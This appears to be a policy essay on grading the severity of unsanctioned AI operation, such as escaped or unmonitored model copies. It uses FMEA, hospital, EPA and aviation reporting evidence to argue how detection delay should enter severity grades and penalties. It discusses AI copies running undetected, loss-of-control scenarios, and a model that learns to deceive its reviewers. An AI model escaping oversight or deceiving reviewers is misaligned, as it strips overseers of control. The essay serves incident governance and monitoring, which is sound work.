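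Under the third proposal, called "inverse negligence", a company pays extra for any harm it would have fixed if it had known about it. Not knowing therefore costs the company more, whereas US environmental law tends to punish a company more severely if it knew about a violation and did not fix it. Inverse negligence resembles constructive knowledge, except that it raises the penalty instead of starting a deadline. To apply it, a regulator must estimate what fixing the problem would have cost. That may be easier for an unsanctioned process, which an engineer could often have ended cheaply, than for a chemical plant.

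### Hospital units that recorded more errors

In theory, fear of a penalty reduces reporting. One of the best-known studies of this effect, Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), examined medication errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals. Better-led units had higher recorded error rates, although she had expected them to make fewer errors.

For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reviewing patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. The rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days. Edmondson separately surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, of whom 159 replied. The recorded error rate correlated at 0.74 with how well the nurse manager coached the staff and at 0.76 with how well members thought their unit performed.

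The way investigators learned of the errors helps explain this. The correlation with the manager's coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31, too weak to be statistically significant, for errors that a chart review also revealed. A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates or survey results, interviewed staff and ranked the units by how openly they discussed mistakes. That ranking largely matched the recorded rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

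The correlations are imprecise because the study covered only eight units. A more direct measure of willingness to report correlated at 0.55 with the error rate, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson also acknowledges that the data do not distinguish the errors staff made from the errors that were detected, so well-led units may have made fewer errors than other units, the same number, or more. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a climate of fear hides errors than it is for any claim about how many errors occurred.

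The same caution applies to comparisons between AI developers, because a ranking based on METR's catalogue might put the most open company last. A scale that rated incidents as more severe when they were discovered long after they happened would make such a ranking even less fair, because a company that searches its archives will report more old incidents.

Openness can also vary within a company. In *Secret Errors Kill*, Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that the differences arose in small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and could appear between wards of the same hospital. So a developer's promise not to punish staff for reporting unsanctioned operation may have little effect on a team whose manager reacts badly to bad news.

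### Environmental violations that companies reported themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to encourage self-reporting with its Audit Policy of December 1995. A company that finds a violation through a systematic audit, discloses it within 10 days and corrects it within 60 can avoid the punitive part of the fine. If it found the violation another way but meets the remaining conditions, that part is cut by 75 percent. The EPA can still recover what the company gained by breaking the rules.

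The 10 days run from the company's discovery of the violation, so an old violation can qualify. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused or might cause serious harm. A similar rule for AI would encourage developers to search their old records. If it copied the exclusion, however, it would not cover the incidents that regulators most need to know about.

The evidence on voluntary disclosure programs is mixed. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators moved their enforcement efforts away from companies that had voluntarily disclosed violations. Companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves then complied better with the law and improved their environmental performance, so the regulators' trust seems to have been justified on average. But in an earlier draft, Toffel and Short reported clear improvement only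 at facilities with clean past records and found no evidence of it at facilities with worse records.

The violations that companies choose to report may also be the least important ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations disclosed under the policy between 1994 and 1999 with those that regulators detected. More than 90 percent of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping, and the typical one was relatively minor. Companies may have hidden more serious violations, or they may have had no reason to disclose them because the policy excluded serious harm.

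*Corporate self policing and the environment* provides similar evidence. It compares all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that did not use it but whose violations became known. Large companies were more likely to use the policy, and companies tended to use it to disclose failures to file reports rather than emissions or permit violations. The study found no evidence that more inspections and enforcement led to more disclosure.

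That last result fits poorly with the simple model, in which a higher chance of discovery should make silence less attractive. Other evidence supports the model: in a 2007 draft, Toffel and Short review studies in which companies reported themselves mostly when they feared that regulators would catch them. The findings may differ because inspections encourage reporting only if they are frequent or well targeted enough to change how likely a company thinks it is to be caught.

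Complete immunity seems to go too far. The economists Guerrero and Innes compared industries across US states from 1989 to 2003, when many states passed laws to protect companies that audited themselves. Laws that kept audit documents out of court or offered limited immunity from penalties tended to reduce toxic pollution and the number of government inspections. Laws that offered sweeping immunity increased both. Companies under those laws had less reason to prevent pollution. For AI, this suggests reducing the penalty for a reported operation without removing the developer's responsibility for the damage.

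### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation has long separated learning about errors from punishing them. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others report errors and near misses in confidence. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports and has no power to punish anyone.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives a fine or licence suspension for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within 10 days. The 10 days can start when the pilot became aware of the violation, or should have. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. The FAA can still record that a violation took place, so a regulator can waive the penalty and keep an accurate record.

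The system has collected well over a million reports, so evidently many people think reporting is safe or useful. But reporting is voluntary, so the count cannot show how many errors pilots keep to themselves. It also cannot show how much safer the reports have made flying, because aviation has changed in many other ways since 1976.

Confidentiality would be harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a few companies that train the most capable models. A report about an agent that escaped a particular kind of test might identify the company even with its name removed. Aviation's protection also goes mainly to individuals, and it does not free an airline from paying for damage. A comparable system for AI might work better for engineers who report what they see than for the companies that employ them.

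### Employees who report what a company keeps quiet

Employees can raise the chance that an operation comes to light. SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report serious risks, and it requires large developers to let staff raise concerns anonymously inside the company. In the first example above, suppose this protection raises the chance that an unreported operation becomes public from 20 to 50 percent. The expected cost of staying silent then rises from 2 to 5. If reporting an old operation cost 10, the developer would still save money by staying silent, but any penalty below 5 for reporting would now make reporting less expensive than silence.

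The effect on monitoring is less straightforward. Pfaff and Sanchirico list whistleblowing as one reason that investigating makes a fine more likely. A company that fears its investigators will blow the whistle may hire fewer of them or ask them narrower questions. In the second example, looking and then staying silent would cost 3 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 5.5, so a developer that looked would prefer to report and pay 4. But not looking would still cost only 1, since employees can't reveal an operation that nobody at the company has noticed.

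Whistleblower protection would improve monitoring more if it also covered employees who report that their company isn't checking for unsanctioned AI operation. An engineer can know that nobody reads the logs without knowing what is in them.

### A grade without a penalty

Supporters of a higher grade for undetected operation can answer that a severity grade describes an incident and need not lead to a penalty. The IAEA uses INES to inform the public, and the FAA can record a violation without punishing it. An AI regulator could similarly give a high grade to a past operation that went undetected and promise not to fine the developer that reported it.

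That promise would cover only the regulator's own penalties. Customers might cancel contracts, investors might withdraw, and people whose systems an agent had entered might use the grade in court. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, companies that audited themselves feared private lawsuits as well as government fines. In response, 21 US states had protected audit documents from use as evidence by 2000. Staff might also feel judged by their own managers, like the nurse in Edmondson's study who felt "on trial".

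Suppose the law imposes no fine, but a published high grade costs the developer contracts worth 10 and a lower grade costs it contracts worth 2. A developer that finds an old operation has the same choice as in the first example, and staying silent again costs it less. Competition could make this worse, since a rival that never looks for such operations can point to its clean record.

Companies can also damage their reputation by keeping quiet. Prime Minister Albanese's complaint about the Medicare breach was largely about OpenAI's delay in reporting it, and California has accused the company in a lawsuit of disclosing too few of its cases. If developers expect to lose more than 50 from exposure, the threat to their reputation is enough to make reporting worthwhile in the first example. It is unclear how much AI developers lose by reporting or by being exposed, and an executive deciding whether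 to report may give more weight to a certain loss now than to a possible larger one later.

A regulator could keep individual grades confidential and publish only totals. SB 53 already exempts developers' incident reports from the state's public records law. Confidentiality would reduce the commercial cost of reporting, but the organizations whose systems an agent had entered would still need to know, and they could disclose the incident publicly, as Hugging Face did. The public would lose a way to compare developers, which is one reason to publish grades.

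The reply also weakens an argument for the higher grade. A grade gives a developer a reason to monitor only if it has consequences for the developer, and consequences serious enough to encourage monitoring can also discourage the developer from reporting an operation that went unnoticed for months. Separate rules for monitoring and reporting would avoid this conflict, because a regulator could penalize a developer for failing to monitor and reduce the penalty for anything the developer later found and reported.

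Grading hypothetical scenarios is less of a problem, since the developer has no incident to hide. A planner might give a higher grade to a copy that could run unnoticed for a month. If the grade determines which safeguards the developer must have, the developer can lower the grade by improving its monitoring. The developer might exaggerate how good its monitoring is, but a regulator can test the claim by asking an outside team to start a harmless unauthorized process and timing how long the developer takes to notice.

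## Comparing ways to include detection in a severity grade

A planner imagining a future escape, a team responding to an alarm and a regulator reviewing an old incident all need severity grades, but one grading rule may not suit them all. They could include detection in at least five ways:

- Consequences only. The grade reflects known harm, so detection matters only if it changed the harm.
- A separate level. Any operation that went unnoticed for more than a day goes on a level of its own, above every operation that people knew about.
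- Two axes. The grader records severity and detection delay side by side and does not combine them.
- A multiplied score. The grader ranks severity and detection separately, then multiplies the ranks.
- A provisional grade. The grader starts from the plausible worst case and revises the grade once investigators know the extent of the operation.

### The same four cases under each scheme

Four invented cases show how the schemes differ:

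- The brief copy starts without permission on its developer's cluster, and an engineer stops it within an hour.
- The idle copy is the same program on the same cluster, but nobody finds it for 60 days. Complete logs later show that it did nothing.
- The unstoppable operation runs on thousands of machines in many countries and has destroyed a great deal of data. Its developer has known about it since the first day, but nobody can shut it down.
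- The log traces are 40 days old and show that an unauthorized copy once ran. The other logs are gone, so nobody knows what the copy did or whether it is still running.

In the table, severity and detection rank both run from 1 to 10. A detection rank of 1 means somebody noticed the operation within a day, and a rank of 10 means it went unnoticed for more than 30 days. The severity grades are judgments, and another grader might assign different ones.

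| Case | Consequences only | Separate level | Two axes | Multiplied score | Provisional grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief copy | 2 | 2 | Severity 2, under an hour | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Idle copy | 2 | Top level | Severity 2, 60 days | 2 × 10 = 20 | 7, then 2 after the logs are checked |
| Unstoppable operation | 9 | 9 | Severity 9, no delay | 9 × 1 = 9 | 10 while it continues |
| Log traces | 2 | Top level | Severity 2 so far, at least 40 days | 2 × 10 = 20 | 8 until more is known |

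The separate level and the multiplied score both rank the idle copy above the unstoppable operation, although the idle copy harmed nobody. With a separate level, a known operation by definition can't reach the top level, however much damage it does. With the multiplied score, an operation noticed on the first day can score at most 10, while anything with a severity of 2 that goes unnoticed for more than a month scores 20.

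A milder version of the separate level would add, say, two ranks for late detection. The idle copy would then get a 4, well below the unstoppable operation but still above the brief copy, which had the same effects.

The multiplied score could instead use detectability. The brief copy and the idle copy would then get the same score, because they are the same program in the same place. If both had a detectability rank of 3, each would score 6, below the unstoppable operation's 9. But with a rank of 5, each would score 10, which would reverse the order again.

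Grading detection delay and severity on separate axes avoids the reversal because it doesn't produce a single ranking. The idle copy has the longer delay, and the unstoppable operation is more severe. Anyone who needs to rank one above the other still has to decide how much weight to give delay relative to severity.

Grading only consequences works well for three of the cases but badly for the log traces. It gives them the same grade as a copy that certainly did nothing, even though they could be the first sign of another unstoppable operation. Of the five approaches, only the provisional grade separates the traces from the idle copy once investigators have checked that copy's logs.

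A weakness of the provisional grade is that graders may disagree about which worst case is plausible. They could reduce this disagreement by writing down the scenario behind each grade and the evidence that would lower it. For the log traces, that evidence may never turn up. Years without any sign of the copy would justify lowering the grade, but probably not as far as complete logs could.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

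The multiplied score comes from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers use to anticipate how a product or process could fail. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, traces FMEA to a 1949 US military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s.

An FMEA team goes through a design part by part. For each possible failure, UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* lists questions such as what might cause it, how serious its effects could be, how people would detect it and which safeguards exist. A headlight switch, for example, might stick in cold weather and drain the battery. The team then rates three things from 1 to 10:

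- Severity is how bad the effect would be. A 10 can mean danger to people without warning.
- Occurrence is how often the cause is likely to arise.
- Detection is how hard it would be to catch the failure or its cause. A 10 means that existing checks would probably miss it.

*Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) describes the last rating as the difficulty of detection in advance. The rating is therefore a judgment about checks, made before anything has failed, and is closer to detectability than to a record of what people noticed.

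Teams traditionally multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, then deal with the failures that have the highest numbers first. Suppose one failure could kill somebody but is very unlikely and easy to catch, so its number is 10 × 1 × 2 = 20. Another would be a minor annoyance, but it is slightly more likely and would escape every check, so its number is 2 × 2 × 10 = 40 and the team would deal with it first.

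Kmenta and Ishii point out in *Scenario-Based Failure Modes and Effects Analysis Using Expected Cost* that ranks show only order, so multiplying them is not a valid operation. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily five times worse. Suppose the grave failure would do a million units of harm, has a one in a million chance of arising and would slip past the checks 5 percent of the time. Its expected harm is 0.05. If the annoyance would do 10 units of harm, has a one in 100,000 chance of arising and always slips past, its expected harm is 0.0001. The grave failure is then 500 times the larger risk, although its product of ranks is half as large. The same ranks could also stand for quantities that make the annoyance the larger risk, so the product can't show which risk is larger.

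The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different products. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* criticizes the scale for its gaps and for giving the same value to very different failures.

### Why the car industry stopped multiplying

The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), which publishes guidance for North American suppliers, already advised against relying mainly on the risk priority number in *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2008). It also advised against setting a threshold above which a team must act. According to Quality Digest (2020), the older approach also required attention to any severity of 9 or 10, whatever the risk priority number was.

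In June 2019, AIAG and VDA, the German car industry association, replaced their separate manuals with a joint handbook. Suppliers to both markets had been working with two sets of rating tables, as VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) explains. The handbook also replaced the product of the severity, occurrence and detection ratings with an "action priority" of high, medium or low. Gray's *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2019) explains that the product was replaced because it weights the three ratings equally and can't distinguish between combinations that give the same number.

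A team finds the action priority by looking up a failure's three ratings in a table that gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Barsalou compares a dangerous failure, rated 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 2 for detection, with a minor one rated 2, 6 and 10. Multiplying the ratings gives 120 for both, but the dangerous failure has a high action priority and the minor one a low priority.

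In some cases, the new table removes the false ordering without putting the grave failure first. The two failures with products of 20 and 40, for example, both get a low priority, because the grave one has the lowest occurrence rating. Barsalou stresses that an action priority ranks how urgently a team should improve its controls, not how large the risk is.

Detection can still matter a great deal in the table. For a failure with a severity of 9 or 10 and an occurrence of 2 or 3, the priority is low if the detection rating is 4 or less, medium at 5 or 6, and high at 7 or more. At the same occurrence, a failure with a severity of 2 or 3 has a low priority however hard it is to notice. An AI developer could adopt the same principle by spending most on monitoring for operations that could do serious harm, and by not treating an idle copy as an emergency just because nobody had noticed it.

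Barsalou also compared the two methods on 10,000 randomly generated combinations of ratings. A threshold of 100 for the product would have required action on 625 failures with a low action priority and missed 249 with a high one. Real factories would get different figures, but the comparison shows how often the methods can disagree.

### What FMEA does with detection in AI systems

Researchers have begun to adapt FMEA to AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies an extension of FMEA that ranks failures by severity and probability and usually leaves out detection. Its example is a system that learns to deceive its reviewers because its training rewards outputs that trick them. The failure's catastrophic severity and low but nonzero probability are enough to give it an extreme score. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) includes detection but keeps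 it separate from effects, listing each failure's observable signals alongside its causes and controls.

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) rates failures by severity, probability and scope. Scope includes how many parts of a system a failure affects and how long its effects last. A delay in noticing a failure would therefore count toward scope if it made the effects last longer. The method sorts failures that a monitor has already flagged, so a detection rating would add little.

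In FMEA, better detection normally doesn't lower the severity rating. Barsalou explains that new checks change the detection rating, while lowering the severity rating requires a redesign that makes the harmful effect impossible. But some products respond to their own faults, such as a car that detects a steering fault and slows down. AIAG (2019) announced a supplement for these products as one of the main additions to the 2019 handbook.

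ReliaSoft's *Supplemental FMEA for Monitoring and System Response (FMEA-MSR)* describes two severities, one for the failure if nothing responds and one for the failure after the system has detected the fault and responded. A separate rating covers how likely the system is to detect the fault. A planner could treat unsanctioned AI operation the same way, by estimating the harm with and without a response and then combining the two estimates using the chance of detection, which should enter the calculation only once.

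### Counting detection twice

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 1 percent chance of an unsanctioned operation in the coming year, and a 20 percent chance that it would stay undetected if it happened. It would do 1 unit of harm if somebody detected it and 50 units if nobody did. The average severity of an operation is:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 10.8

Multiplying by the 1 percent chance that an operation happens gives the expected harm:

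0.01 × 10.8 = 0.108

The error is easy to make if one team estimates severity and another estimates the chance of detection. The second team receives the 10.8, takes it for the harm of an undetected operation, and multiplies by 20 percent:

0.01 × 10.8 × 0.2 = 0.0216

The result is one fifth of the right figure, because the 10.8 already includes the 20 percent.

The mistake also makes monitoring look less valuable than it is. If better monitoring cut the chance of staying undetected from 20 to 10 percent, the expected harm would fall by 0.049, from 0.108 to 0.059. The faulty calculation would show a fall of only about 0.016, from 0.0216 to 0.0059. A developer using it would see about a third of the benefit and might decide that the monitoring was too expensive.

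Double counting can also exaggerate the risk. Suppose each level on a planner's scale is ten times as severe as the one below, and the planner moves the undetected operation up a level because nobody notices it. Its harm of 50 was already an estimate of what the system would do while nobody was watching, but the move raises it to 500. The expected harm becomes 0.01 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 500) = 1.008, which is more than nine times too high.

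Planners can avoid both errors by listing the two outcomes separately. A detected operation has a probability of 0.008 and does 1 unit of harm, so it adds 0.008 to the expected harm. An undetected one has a probability of 0.002 and does 50 units, so it adds 0.1. The total is again 0.108. More than nine tenths of it comes from the undetected operation, even though four out of five operations would be detected.

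### Matching the scheme to the purpose

For forecasting, consequences are the right thing to grade, as long as the planner separates detected from undetected outcomes. Kmenta and Ishii propose a version of FMEA that describes whole scenarios and compares their expected costs. Detection then changes the probability of each scenario and the harm in it, so a detection rank is unnecessary. The planner can apply the same method to a threat model that ends with the loss of control by measuring harm as lost ability to intervene.

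People directing an emergency response need the provisional grade, because they have to act before they know the consequences. In one of the cases that Gomez and colleagues used to test their escalation rules, a platform for AI agents had exposed its database. The actual harm was 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, but it could have been 4 or 5 if somebody had exploited the weakness. The rules led to an alert rather than full escalation. They also treat irreversibility separately, in four parts: whether people can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technical systems, and restore society to its earlier state. A team with only log traces could ask which of these may no longer be possible.

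A high provisional grade should not trigger every available measure. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the log traces belong to an operation that would do 1,000 units of harm. Isolating the affected cluster would itself do 10 units of harm but would prevent half of the operation's harm, or 25 units on average, so it is worthwhile. Shutting down a regional network would do 500 units of harm and prevent at most 50 on average. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* puts targeted isolation in a milder class of response than network shutdowns. The worst case is a good reason to start with the mild measures, but responders should have stronger evidence before they take the more harmful ones.

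Daily monitoring is a more routine version of the same task. Boston and colleagues tested their method on 220 runs of an early test version of a system that processed accounting documents containing planted errors. Fixed rules sent 243 critical findings to people and left 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking. The severity levels determined which findings people should review, which is a sensible use for a provisional grade. However, the system had known defects, and none of the findings concerned unsanctioned operation.

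Grading damage and detection on two separate axes is best for comparing past incidents. Researchers can then check whether detection delays are getting shorter, or whether late discoveries tend to follow worse damage. A combined score would obscure both patterns. The detection entry should include who noticed the incident, because two services with the same average delay could depend on very different means of detection. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

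Incidents are already hard to compare, even without a mixed scale. Sidhu and colleagues find that some databases include events that could have caused harm while others require actual harm, and that AI has no standard system for classifying incidents. They think having several classifications can be useful because each helps answer a different question. One existing scheme marks each label as "known" or "potential". The same marks could show whether a severity grade describes established harm or a worst case.

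Adding detection to the severity weight could also distort trends. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) weights each self-driving vehicle incident by severity and adds up the weights for each period. Because 96 percent of the incidents were negligible or minor, the weighted totals could show little more than a simple count. If an AI developer searched its archives and found 20 old, harmless copies, they would add 20 to the total at a weight of 1 each. If each had a weight of 10 for having gone unnoticed, they would add 200, and a thorough search would look like a sudden decline in safety.

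Penalties should be based on the final consequences, with separate charges for poor monitoring and for failing to report, since a penalty that rises with delay can discourage a developer from reporting what it finds. A provisional grade is a poor basis for a fine because it includes harm that may never have happened.

### For and against a separate level

A separate level for undetected operations makes most sense in planning. While nobody knows about an operation, no safeguard that depends on a person's decision can work. The harm then depends on what the system does, which planners can hardly estimate, and the most likely outcome may be misleading. If an undetected operation has a 95 percent chance of doing 1 unit of harm and a 5 percent chance of doing 1,000, its average harm is about 51 units. A planner who graded the most likely outcome would give it the same severity as an operation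 that staff stopped within an hour. A fixed higher level prevents that mistake without any calculation. Grading by average harm would also place the undetected operation almost two levels higher on a scale with tenfold steps, like the nuclear event scale.

Opponents can accept all of this and reply that the fiftyfold difference is a difference in consequences. A planner who has estimated it has already graded the undetected operation higher, so the extra level counts it twice. A planner who hasn't can assign a provisional worst-case grade, which is equally cautious at the start. Once complete logs show that the idle copy did nothing, its provisional grade falls to 2, whereas a separate level would stay the same because the copy will always have gone unnoticed for 60 days. An emergency team that ranked its work by that level would still be investigating the idle copy while the unstoppable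 operation destroyed more data.

Supporters could respond by using the level only in planning scenarios where an operation could do serious harm and stays undetected throughout. They would drop the level once investigators established what a real operation did. The level would then be a default estimate of harm, which a planner should replace if a better estimate is available.
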